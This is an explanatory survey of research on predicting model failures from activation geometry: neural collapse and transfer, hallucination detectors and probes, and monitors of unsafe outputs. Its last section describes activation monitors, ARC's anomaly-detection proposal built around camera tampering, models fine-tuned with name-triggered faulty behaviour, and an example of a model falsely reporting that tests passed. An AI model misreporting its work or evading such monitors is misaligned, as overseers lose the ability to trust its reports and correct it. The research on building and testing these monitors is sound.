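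Anthony and Kamnitsas used the two kinds of score in sequence instead of adding them. They first rejected images with a large Mahalanobis distance, then rejected the least confident of the remaining answers. The answers they kept were more accurate than the original set, and fewer of them came from images with rulers or annotations. Rejecting by softmax confidence alone had left most of those images in, and rejecting by Mahalanobis distance alone had sometimes lowered accuracy. Using both scores meant rejecting more images, which in a hospital means more scans for doctors to read.

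## Can a model's geometry warn of failure before it meets new data?

A model's geometry can give some warning of failure, mainly of poor performance on new classes. Among image classifiers of similar accuracy, those that compress each training class heavily in feature space tend to do worse when reused for new classes. Measurements of this compression are a poor guide to how well a classifier performs on noisy or faded pictures of the classes it was trained on.

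Scores such as Mahalanobis distance apply to one input at a time. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) instead assess the whole model, using only images of its original classes. They compare this to measuring cholesterol, which doctors linked to heart disease before anyone had worked out the biology.

### The cloud of a class

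The activations for all the images of one class form a cloud. To measure how easily a network's clouds can be separated, Chou and colleagues imagine projecting them onto a random space with fewer dimensions, much as a solid object casts a flat shadow. If the space has enough dimensions, a flat boundary can still separate the classes. N_crit is the smallest number of dimensions at which this works at least half the time, so a lower value means that the clouds are easier to separate:

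N_crit = P·D / (Ψ·(1 + R⁻²))

P is the number of clouds. D, the effective dimension, is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud spreads. R, the effective radius, is the size of that spread relative to the cloud centre's distance from the origin. Ψ (psi), the effective utility, is a number between 0 and 1 that falls when a network compresses its clouds without making them easier to separate. D, R and Ψ give extra weight to the points that most limit where the boundary can go.

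For two clouds with D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N_crit is 20 / (0.9 × 2), or about 11. Halving D would halve N_crit.

Utility (Ψ) is easiest to understand when the clouds are tiny. If R shrinks to 0.01, P·D / (1 + R⁻²) is only 0.002. But even two single points, in unrelated directions from the origin, need about one dimension to be separable half the time. Ψ must therefore fall to about 0.002 to keep the formula correct, because most of the shrinking did not make the clouds easier to separate.

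Chou and colleagues found that a low D was a warning sign of failure on new data, even though it makes the training classes easier to separate.

### Similar accuracy, different transfer

The researchers trained five types of network on CIFAR-10, including ResNets and VGGs, with two training algorithms and 16 combinations of settings for each. Every network scored above 99% on its training images and between 88% and 95% on the test images. They then froze the encoder and fitted a new linear classifier to its activations for CIFAR-100, whose classes the network had never learned. The new classifier's accuracy measures transfer, meaning how useful the old features are for new classes.

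Networks with almost the same test accuracy could transfer very differently. Test accuracy predicted transfer only weakly and inconsistently, whereas networks with low D and low Ψ consistently transferred worse. This pattern held across network sizes, for both training algorithms, and when the new classes came from ImageNet.

Chou and colleagues suggest that compressed clouds result from overspecialised features. A network that recognises cows partly by the grass around them can use few features and still do well on ordinary cow photographs, but those features may be of little use for anything else. They did not test this explanation directly.

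However, more dimensions are not always better. Untrained networks have very high-dimensional activations but transfer poorly, so comparing dimensionality only makes sense between trained networks of similar accuracy.

### Choosing between two sets of weights

A more realistic test used 20 architectures from the software library PyTorch, which offers two sets of trained weights for each. The newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. Chou and colleagues predicted that the set with higher D and Ψ would transfer better, and made no prediction if the two measures disagreed or the differences were within the measurement error. They then fitted new linear classifiers for nine other datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

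For one RegNet, a type of convolutional network, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 78.0% to 80.9% but lowered D from 11.1 to 8.6. Accuracy on cars fell from 53.9% to 40.6%, and on aircraft from 42.8% to 25.9%.

The paper reports that, overall, choosing by geometry gave the better weights in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing by ordinary accuracy did so in 37%. The text mentions predictions for 15 architectures, which would make 135 comparisons at nine each, but the detailed results list only 14 architectures. Since 14 × 9 is 126, the total appears to be right and the 15 a mistake.

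The 37% probably covers different comparisons. The exact figure is 37.22%, which matches 67 out of 180, or all 20 architectures on nine datasets. The detailed results allow a comparison on the same 126:

| Architectures | Comparisons | Geometry right | Ordinary accuracy right | "Pick the less accurate weights" right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 RegNets | 72 | 58 | 14 | 58 |
| 3 vision transformers | 27 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
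| MobileNet and ResNet-152 | 18 | 14 | 4 | 14 |
| Wide ResNet | 9 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 126 | 92 (73%) | 40 (32%) | 85 (67%) |

The rule in the last column, which always picks the older, less accurate weights, does almost as well as geometry. The two rules made the same choice for 13 of the 14 architectures and differed only on the Wide ResNet, where geometry was clearly better. The 126 comparisons are far from independent, since more than half come from RegNets. On vision transformers, geometry was right less than half the time.

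The choice of D and Ψ matters little. Chou and colleagues tried several other measures of compression, alone and in pairs, and these were right in 62% to 76% of comparisons.

None of these measures has an obvious danger level that applies to every model. With their older weights, MobileNet had a D of 13.1 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 had a D of 9.6, but ViT-B/16 transferred better on all nine datasets, with 80% accuracy on cars compared with MobileNet's 53%. The measures are more useful for choosing between versions of one architecture.

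Even then, the choice matters less if the engineer can retrain the whole network. When Chou and colleagues did this on flowers and cars, both sets of weights reached similar accuracy, although the older set sometimes learned faster.

### When the classes stay the same

The link between compressed clouds and poor performance did not hold when Chou and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks under a covariate shift, where the images change but the labels remain valid. They used corrupted images, such as noisy, foggy or pixelated ones. The original output layer could still give the right answer, so they did not fit a new classifier. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor in this test, though not a perfect one.

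This makes sense if compression mostly removes information that the original classes don't need. A network that no longer separates dog breeds can still recognise a dog in fog, and will have trouble only when it has to identify the breed. An engineer therefore needs to know which kind of change to expect before choosing a measurement. For a hospital that buys a new scanner but diagnoses the same diseases, accuracy on the old scans may be a better guide than the shape of the activation clouds.

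### Neural collapse and the tunnel effect

The extreme form of this compression is neural collapse, which Vardan Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. Late in training, the activations of each class shrink towards their mean. The class means spread out until they are all equally far apart, and the output layer's weight vectors line up with them. Pearce and colleagues found these weight vectors to be almost evenly spread.

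Collapse can help ordinary accuracy because small, evenly spaced clouds leave wide margins between classes. But it can hurt transfer because it discards the differences within each class, which neither a new classifier nor a detector can recover. In a fully collapsed CIFAR-10 network, a new classifier would have only nine directions to use, because ten class means can differ along at most nine.

Compression can begin well before the last hidden layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) fitted a linear classifier to every layer of several networks. In a 19-layer VGG trained on CIFAR-10, the first seven layers were enough to reach 98% of the final accuracy. The remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, reduced the activations to about as many directions as there were classes. On ten classes taken from CIFAR-100, the linear classifiers were usually most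 accurate just before the tunnel and became less accurate inside it.

That pattern is common in small experiments but not universal. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 networks and compared transfer from the last hidden layer with transfer from the best layer. In 39 networks, the last hidden layer kept less than 80% of the best layer's accuracy, while in four it kept at least 95%. Training on more classes, on sharper images or on randomly cropped and flipped copies weakened the effect. Most of the eight widely used ImageNet models they examined had no tunnel. They warn against generalizing from CIFAR, which is where Chou and colleagues found their pattern. The PyTorch comparison suggests, however, that the pattern partly holds in larger models.

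### Does collapse cause poor transfer?

To test whether collapse causes the damage, researchers have to vary it. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) did this in two parts of a network in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*. During training, they discouraged collapse in the encoder by pushing each activation away from its nearest neighbour, and encouraged it in a later block by freezing that block's weights in an evenly spaced arrangement.

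In a VGG trained on 100 ImageNet classes, the collapsed layer had a lower error on the original classes than a less collapsed layer (12.6% against 15.5%) and was better at detecting images of new classes (an FPR95 of 65% against 88%). But its transfer error was higher, at 66% against 42%. Yang, Kar and colleagues, by contrast, found that compression hurt detection in networks trained on narrow domains, because it had removed the features that a detector needs.

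Comparing two layers of one network does not isolate the effect of collapse, because the layers also differ in depth and in how they were trained. Comparing the whole method with ordinary training is more informative, and in that comparison the gains in transfer varied by architecture. The error fell from 49.5% to 41.9% for the VGG and from 49.4% to 47.7% for a ResNet-18, but only from 52.7% to 52.6% for a small vision transformer.

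Even the VGG result has another possible explanation. The method also replaced batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling activations during training, with another technique. When Harun and colleagues restored batch normalisation and kept the rest of the method, the transfer error rose to 52.0%, higher than with ordinary training. The encoder also became more collapsed, as their account predicts, but normalisation affects training in many other ways that could also have raised the error.

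*Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos et al., 2026) reports contrary evidence. It introduces NONL, a training method that brings networks closer to neural collapse by comparing the directions of activations and weight vectors while ignoring their lengths. The paper compares NONL with ordinary training and with ETF+DR, an earlier method that fixes the output weights in an evenly spaced arrangement from the start. The table shows the effective number of directions in which a class's activations spread (fewer means more collapse) and the average score on eight transfer datasets.

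| Training method | Directions within a class (CIFAR-100) | Average transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.4 | 67.0% |
| ETF+DR | 18.4 | 54.6% |
| NONL | 11.4 | 70.7% |

Both alternatives produced far more collapse than ordinary training, but one transferred much worse and the other better, so the amount of collapse alone cannot explain the difference in transfer. (The two columns probably describe different networks, since CIFAR-100 is one of the transfer datasets.) NONL also lowered the error on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 25.0% to 23.5% and improved performance on corrupted ones, which fits Chou and colleagues' finding that good performance on one tends to go with good performance on the other.

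The number and type of new classes may explain part of the disagreement. Chou and colleagues cite Tomer Galanti and colleagues, who found in 2022 that collapse can extend to new classes if a network has trained on enough classes with enough examples. The new classes then form tight, separate clouds that a new classifier can easily tell apart. Koromilas and colleagues acknowledge that collapsed features may still be poor at separating finer categories within a training class, such as breeds of dog.

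It also matters which directions collapse. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that a model can learn new classes from a few examples if the variation within each class is small along the directions that separate the classes, even if it is large in other directions. This suggests that measuring variation along those directions would be better, but an engineer needs examples of the new classes to find them, so the measurement can't give a warning before the model meets new data.

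### Effective dimension in other kinds of model

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for a link between dimension and accuracy across 52 ImageNet classifiers and 23 language models. Yadav's effective dimension needs no labels. It pools the activations from all classes, finds the variance λ along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and computes

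(sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

Variances of 1, 1 and 1 give a dimension of 3, while variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2, because one direction has most of the variance.

Among the image classifiers, a higher dimension in the final layer went with higher accuracy. After adjusting for model size, the correlation was 0.67 when Yadav measured the activations on ImageNet photographs and 0.75 when he used CIFAR-10 images. Yadav's measure differs from the one Chou and colleagues used, although the results seem to agree. If 1,000 equally common classes collapsed completely to evenly spaced points, each class would have no spread, but the dimension of all the classes pooled together would be 999. A high pooled dimension can therefore mean that the classes are well spread out from one another, even if each one is fully compressed.

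The relationship reversed in language models. Yadav fine-tuned eight text encoders, such as BERT, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. The most accurate encoder (95.3%) had a dimension of 1.27, the least accurate (83.5%) had a dimension of 4.43, and the correlation between dimension and accuracy was −0.96. Collapse may explain the change of sign, though Yadav doesn't propose this. Two collapsed classes differ along a single direction, so a well-trained network should have a dimension close to 1 on this task.

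Yadav also measured 15 models that generate text, including versions of GPT-2 and Qwen, and reports a correlation of 0.69 with "representation quality". This correlation is between the final layer's dimension and the logarithm of its ratio to the first layer's dimension. Some correlation is to be expected because the final dimension appears in both quantities. This part of the study also did not measure accuracy, so the result is not evidence that geometry predicts these models' errors.

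### Correlation and cause

Yadav argues that the link is causal, based on an experiment that added random noise to the activations of trained CIFAR-10 networks. As the noise grew, a ResNet-18's dimension rose from 9.8 to 229 and its accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points. A DenseNet's accuracy fell by 76 points. But noise damages activations as well as spreading them in every direction, so the damage may have caused the errors, rather than the rise in dimension. The result also conflicts with the finding that higher dimension went with better accuracy among the 52 classifiers.

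In a second experiment, Yadav removed directions instead. Keeping only nine of the ResNet's 512 directions left its accuracy on the original task almost unchanged, while keeping eight lowered it by about three points. Full collapse would also leave nine directions. Yadav did not test whether the other 503 would have helped with new classes, though Chou and colleagues' results suggest they might.

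The PyTorch comparison has a similar gap. The newer weights came from different training recipes, which often included label smoothing. This method softens the training targets, and it increased confident errors in earlier experiments. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan note that it also strengthens collapse. Label smoothing might compress the clouds and harm transfer separately, in which case the compression would reflect the recipe without causing the failure.

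A warning sign can be useful even if it doesn't cause the failure, as long as the models it is used on resemble those in which researchers found the link. The vision transformers show how easily that condition can fail. Using the sign as a training target is riskier, because adding noise to a network's activations would raise its effective dimension and make its answers worse.

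## Do language models' false statements show up in activation space?

Many false statements do show up in a language model's activations, but whether one does depends on why the model is wrong. When a model has to guess, its activations may be unusual, and its answers tend to vary from one attempt to the next. When it has learned a falsehood, it may give the same wrong answer every time, with activations that look ordinary. Probes trained on labelled answers usually work best. In a 2026 benchmark, one simple probe had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81 on question answering with four open models. But probes can fail badly on topics that differ from those they were trained on.

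### From classes to tokens

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so a small gap between its top two logits may mean only that it could word the same fact in different ways.

Suppose a correct answer has four equally good openings, so the model gives the first token a probability of 0.25 and each of the next three tokens 0.95. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.21. On another question, the model gives a false answer that has only one natural opening. The first token has a probability of 0.9 and the next three again have 0.95 each, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.77. The false answer also scores as more confident on perplexity, a common measure that averages the log-probabilities so that answers of different lengths are comparable. Its perplexity is 1.07, compared with 1.47 for the correct answer, and a lower perplexity means more confidence.

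A large language model's training text produces too many activations to store, and developers rarely publish the text. Researchers therefore measure an activation's distance from a smaller reference set, such as examples of one task, a collection of correct answers, or the prompt itself.

### Distance from a reference set

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) took their reference set from the data used to fine-tune PEGASUS, a language model, to summarise BBC news articles. They averaged the last-layer activations over the tokens of each summary, fitted a Gaussian to the averages for 10,000 reference summaries, and measured each new summary's Mahalanobis distance from it. As in Relative Mahalanobis distance, they then subtracted the distance to a background Gaussian fitted to the model's summaries of general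 web text.

This score distinguished CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones with an AUROC of 0.958. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.424, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the model tended to be more confident on the unfamiliar CNN and Daily Mail articles. For some CNN articles, the model's entire summary was "All images are copyrighted".

Distance was almost useless for ranking summaries of familiar articles by quality, but it helped when familiar and unfamiliar sources were mixed. Ren and colleagues asked people to rate 100 summaries from each of four sources and compared the ratings with perplexity and distance, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. On the familiar BBC articles alone, the correlation was 0.256 for perplexity and 0.053 for distance. When they pooled all four sources, it was 0.300 for perplexity, 0.385 for distance and 0.415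 for the two combined. Distance helped on the pooled set because the model did worse on some of the unfamiliar sources. Image classifiers show much the same pattern.

Later attempts to use this kind of distance on general-purpose models mostly failed. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. On most datasets, rejecting the most distant answers worked about as well as rejecting answers at random.

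They made three changes. First, they measured each token's distance and averaged the distances, instead of averaging the activations first. If one token is three standard deviations above the mean in some direction and another is three below it, their average activation has a distance of zero, but their average squared distance is 9. Second, they built the reference set only from answers that had passed an automatic quality check. Third, they computed distances at every layer and trained a linear regression to predict an answer's quality from them.

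The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B. The metric is the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for rejecting answers at random and 1 for rejecting them in a perfect order.

| Questions | Answer probability | Distances | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
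| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Distances did much worse than the answer's probability on general knowledge, but better on mathematics and exams. Using only good answers in the reference set raised the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on TruthfulQA and a set of medical questions. By then the method no longer tested familiarity alone, because both the reference set and the regression depended on knowing which answers were good.

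To test the method on new topics, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on all the datasets except the one used for testing. The combined score fell from 0.35 to 0.12 on TruthfulQA and from 0.82 to 0.68 on MMLU, but rose slightly on SciQ. A different way of combining distance and probability scored higher in this test, at 0.28 on TruthfulQA and 0.77 on MMLU.

They also tried to find false claims within longer answers by Mistral 7B. Distances had an AUROC of 0.647, compared with 0.620 for the probability of the claim. A version of claim probability designed to ignore differences in wording reached 0.716, and combining it with distances raised the AUROC to 0.750.

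### The prompt as the reference set

Many systems retrieve documents and ask a model to answer from them. The activations for the prompt can then serve as the reference set. *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG* (Oblovatny, Kuleshova et al., 2025) tested whether the activations for the answer's tokens could plausibly come from the same distribution as those for the prompt's tokens. ("Hallucination" usually means output that is plausible but false or unsupported.) The method used labelled examples to choose which parts of the model to measure.

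For Mistral 7B, the AUROC was 0.93 on questions about a short passage, 0.69 on search-engine questions and 0.60 on news summaries, compared with 0.81, 0.45 and 0.54 for perplexity. *HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) instead measured how strongly the activations for the prompt and the answer depend on each other. Averaged over six models and four datasets, this method's AUROC was about 29% higher in relative terms than that of the best other method that needs only one answer and no training.

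This kind of score mainly measures whether an answer follows from the prompt. If a retrieved document gives the wrong date for a battle, an answer that repeats that date is false but may be very close to the reference set.

### The spread of sampled answers

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times, choosing tokens with some randomness, and measure how widely the answers are scattered. This needs no reference set.

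EigenScore does this with the model's own activations. It computes the covariance of the activations for N answers, adds a small constant to the variance in each direction, and averages the logarithms of the N resulting variances. Suppose there are five answers and the constant is 0.001. If the answers are identical, all five variances are 0.001 and the score is −6.9. The score rises to −5.5 if the answers differ along one direction with a variance of 1, and to −1.4 if they differ that much along four directions.

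Other methods measure the convex hull of the model's answers, not of the training data. *Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models Through Convex Hull Analysis* (2024) converts each answer to an embedding (an activation from a separate text model), reduces the embeddings to two dimensions, groups them into clusters and adds up the areas of the clusters' hulls. In *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Phillips, Wu and colleagues object that the total area ignores the distance between clusters. If half the answers are "Canberra" and half are "Sydney", each cluster is tiny, so the total area is close to zero even though the answers disagree.

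Phillips and colleagues measure a single hull around all the answers. They find a few extreme points, each a weighted average of the sampled answers, that best reproduce the answers. The score is the logarithm of the volume these points enclose, adjusted for the number of dimensions. They prove that the unadjusted log-volume is an upper limit on the entropy, or uncertainty, of any distribution of answers inside the hull. The entropy reaches this limit only if the answers fill the hull evenly. On a line, for example, 19 answers at 0 and one at 10 span the same length as 20 answers spread evenly from 0 to 10, although the model is far more certain in the first case.

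Across GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the hull score had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.61 to 0.70 on a set of medical questions. Semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures how evenly they divide among the groups, had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and 0.59 to 0.72 on the medical questions. The geometry therefore improved little on counting the different answers. Neither score requires training on a topic in advance, but the hull method needs some labelled answers to set a threshold, and its accuracy varied a lot between topics.

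*Hallucination Detection* (Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro, 2025) used the distances between answers' embeddings to classify new answers as true or false, with an accuracy of 66%. But all the false answers came from Llama 2, which was asked about events after its training data ended, and all the true answers came from Llama 3, so the method may have partly learned to tell the two models apart.

### Guesses and learned falsehoods

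Measures of spread detect false statements when a model hasn't learned the answer and gives a different one in each sample. If the model has learned a popular myth, it may repeat the myth in every sample, and the spread is then close to zero. The activations the myth produces may also be typical, since text that repeats it is common.

The results of Vazhentsev and colleagues fit this explanation. EigenScore had a rejection ratio of 0.62 on TriviaQA, where many errors are probably failures to recall a fact, but only 0.02 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The answer's probability also did worse on TruthfulQA, but was still somewhat useful. Misconceptions may not fully explain the drop, because TruthfulQA's answers are longer, and EigenScore's ratio was also close to zero on long answers to medical questions.

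Phillips and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to correct errors by replacing the model's default answer with the most typical of its sampled answers. This usually reduced the share of false answers, by as much as 31 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo on one medical dataset. It did not help Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, where most of the samples were also wrong when the default answer was wrong.

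If the activations for myths differ consistently from those for facts, a probe can learn the difference from labelled examples, even when both are equally familiar. The false answers don't need to be rare or scattered.

### A direction between true and false

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) studied what a linear probe learns when it is trained to tell true responses from false ones. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B ready-made true and false responses from TruthfulQA and two collections of dialogues, and recorded the activation at the last token of each response. A probe on the best layer had an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.533 for perplexity.

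Most of the difference between true and false responses lay along one line in activation space. Measuring each response only by its position along the line between the average true activation and the average false one gave an AUROC of 0.834. With that direction removed, a probe on the rest of the activations had an AUROC of 0.499, no better than guessing.

The two averages were 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart along this direction. For two bell curves of equal width, that gap implies an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.87, which matches the measured range. The direction accounted for less than 3% of the total variance, so a distance that adds up deviations in every direction could easily miss the gap. This may be one reason probes did so much better than unsupervised scores here.

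The direction also seems to affect what the model does. In Qwen2.5-7B, strengthening it made the model less truthful on TruthfulQA, and removing it made the model more truthful.

But the direction was different for each dataset. The directions for two datasets had a cosine similarity of about 0.12, so they were nearly at right angles. If activations varied equally in every direction, a gap of 1.4 standard deviations in one dataset would shrink to 0.17 along the other dataset's direction, for an AUROC of about 0.55. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the ordinary cosine is only a rough guide. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) adjusts the cosine for this variation and proves that, under certain conditions, a probe's AUROC on new data rises almost linearly with the adjusted similarity. An engineer would still need labelled examples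 of the new topic to find its direction.

Switching from ready-made responses to the model's own answers was just as damaging, even though the topic stayed the same. Lee and colleagues had an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B answer 817 TruthfulQA questions itself. The probe had an AUROC of 0.943 on ready-made responses, but the direction between true and false ready-made responses had an AUROC of only 0.477 on the model's own answers. A warning system in ordinary use has to judge the model's own answers, so high scores on ready-made responses are weak evidence that it will work.

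### H-Neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for individual neurons that predict false answers. Each neuron adds a vector to its layer's output, and they measured the neuron's contribution by dividing the length of that vector by the length of the total output vector. They averaged this over the tokens that stated the answer, such as a name or date, and separately over filler such as "The answer is".

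The researchers asked each model TriviaQA questions ten times and kept 1,000 that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong to use as training data. The always-wrong questions could still include both guesses and learned falsehoods, because a model could give different wrong answers to the same question. The researchers then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the averages for false answers from those for correct answers and for filler, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-Neurons, which made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons, depending on the model.

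The classifier then labeled single answers to four sets of questions as true or false, using only the tokens that stated the answer. Half the answers in each set were false, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and the accuracy of classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

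| Questions | H-Neurons, average | Worst and best model | Random neurons, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78.8% | 70.1%, 83.6% | 62.4% |
| NQ-Open (general knowledge) | 68.8% | 63.3%, 71.5% | 57.2% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 71.4% | 66.0%, 75.5% | 58.3% |
| Questions about invented things | 80.9% | 43.1%, 96.7% | 62.3% |

The neurons were still somewhat useful on new topics, but accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points on biomedical questions and by 10 on NQ-Open, even though NQ-Open, like TriviaQA, draws on Wikipedia. Changing the dataset can therefore reduce accuracy as much as changing the subject.

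Results varied most on questions about invented things, such as who makes a medicine that does not exist. Classifier accuracy was 96.7% for Llama 3.3 70B but only 43.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than guessing and below the 50.6% for random neurons. For Mistral 7B it was 91.1%, but random neurons reached 80.9%. The correct response to such a question is presumably to say that the thing is unknown, so some classifiers may have done well by distinguishing refusals from answers, which is easier than distinguishing true answers from false ones.

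Gao and colleagues argue that the neurons represent a tendency to comply. When they amplified the neurons' activity, the models generally accepted false premises, gave up correct answers under pressure and followed harmful instructions more often. If they are right, the neurons should be more useful for finding cases where a model answers a question without having learned the answer than for finding cases where it repeats a myth it learned.

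The particular neurons may also matter less than the name suggests. When Lee and colleagues repeatedly chose the 20 most useful neurons using different parts of their data, only four were chosen every time. Many neurons carry overlapping information, so a method that keeps only a few could choose a different set given slightly different data and predict almost as well.

### Comparing the signals on the same answers

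*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using answers the models wrote themselves. GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer was correct. The detectors cover token probability, spread and probes, but not the Mahalanobis score. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B, with SAPLMA as the probe.

| Task | Perplexity | EigenScore | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
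| Answering from retrieved documents | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Summarising news | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Writing code | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Using software tools | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.93 |

The probe was best on every task except code, where EigenScore was slightly ahead. But the probe had an advantage because the benchmark sets aside 60% of each dataset for training, so these results do not show how it performs when the topic changes. On Llama 3.2 3B, detectors that use activations had a slightly lower average AUROC (0.659) than those that use only probabilities (0.665).

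Perplexity did much better here than in the experiments with ready-made responses, and the probe's lead was much smaller. This is probably partly because a model's probabilities are more informative about text it has written than about text from elsewhere, though the datasets also differ.

Vazhentsev and colleagues ranked 14 methods on Llama 3.1 8B over eleven datasets. Their combination of distances and answer probability had the best average rank, 2.9, followed by SAPLMA at 5.5, perplexity at 7.4 and EigenScore at 10.4. But SAPLMA, which did well in *OpenHalDet*, was no better than guessing when they used it to check individual claims, with an AUROC of 0.489. As *Mycelium* (2026) argues, a detector's score depends on both the detector and the benchmark.

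The way researchers average their results can change a probe's score. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tested a single probe on text from six language models whose hallucination rates ranged from 9.3% to 55.8%. The AUROC averaged 0.896 across the six models but was 0.924 when all their text was pooled, because a probe can do well on pooled text partly by separating the models that hallucinate more from those that hallucinate less. The probe used the activations of a separate model that read the text, so detecting an unsupported statement does not always require access to the model that wrote it.

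## Can activation geometry warn of unsafe outputs?

Activation geometry can warn of some unsafe outputs, and Google already uses it to screen requests to its Gemini models. Probes trained on labelled examples of one kind of harm, such as requests for help with a cyberattack, work best as monitors. Monitors that only look for unusual activations have been much less reliable on language models, partly because a harmful request can look ordinary.

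### Novelty monitors and probes

A novelty monitor measures how far a new activation is from activations recorded in normal use, often with Mahalanobis distance or k-NN distance. An engineer can build one without examples of harm. A probe needs such examples because it learns the direction in activation space that best separates harmful cases from harmless ones. It ignores every other direction, so it can miss a kind of harm that its training examples did not include.

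Suppose activations have 1,000 independent features, each with a variance of 1 in normal use. One kind of harm shifts activations by 2 standard deviations along the direction a probe has learned. Another kind, missing from the probe's training data, shifts them by 10 standard deviations at right angles to that direction.

| Kind of harm | AUROC of the probe | AUROC of Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
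| Small shift, in the labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Large shift, not in the labelled examples | 0.50 | 0.93 |

The small shift adds only 4 to the squared distance, which is too little to distinguish from the ordinary variation in the other directions. The large shift adds 100, which often stands out from that variation, but it doesn't change the probe's score.

Many real harms are probably closer to the first row. Language models train on a lot of text about computer security, and a request to break into a network uses much the same vocabulary as a request to protect one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that harmful security requests closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones. If the model complies, the whole exchange may still be familiar to it. A model can also mislead someone during everyday work, for example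 by reporting that a program passed its tests when it never ran them. Meanwhile, a request for a soup recipe in a rare dialect may be far from normal use and still be safe. In image classifiers, too, unfamiliar inputs don't always lead to errors, and errors can occur on familiar inputs.

### Ordinary answers for unusual reasons

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, proposed a more ambitious kind of novelty monitor in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. A model predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. It might predict images of an intact diamond because the diamond will stay in place, or because someone will tamper with the cameras to make it look that way. The predicted images can be identical, so nobody could tell from the output alone which case it is.

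ARC proposes using cases without tampering to find the model's normal reason for such a prediction, then testing whether that reason still applies to each new case. An alarm would mean that the model had reached a normal-looking answer in an abnormal way. This method would not require a list of the possible kinds of tampering in advance. An overview of ARC's research lists this tool as an optional part of the group's programme.

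EleutherAI, another nonprofit research group, tested simpler versions of the idea on language models with a planted fault. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on questions that each included a person's name. The models learned to answer correctly when the question included any of 16 "Alice-like" names, and to follow a faulty rule when it included any of 16 "Bob-like" names. The researchers trained the monitors only on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They then tested the monitors on hard questions with other names from both groups, measuring how well they picked out the questions with Bob-like names.

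Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The averages conceal large differences between tasks, as these results for all the monitors together show:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Llama had learned to follow the faulty rule for populations and sentiment, so there was something to detect, but the monitors performed close to chance.

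Even the better averages are low for a monitor that must rarely raise a false alarm. If the scores of normal and faulty cases followed two bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.816 would catch about 15% of faulty cases while wrongly flagging 1% of normal ones. With an AUROC of 0.741, it would catch about 8% at the same false-alarm rate.

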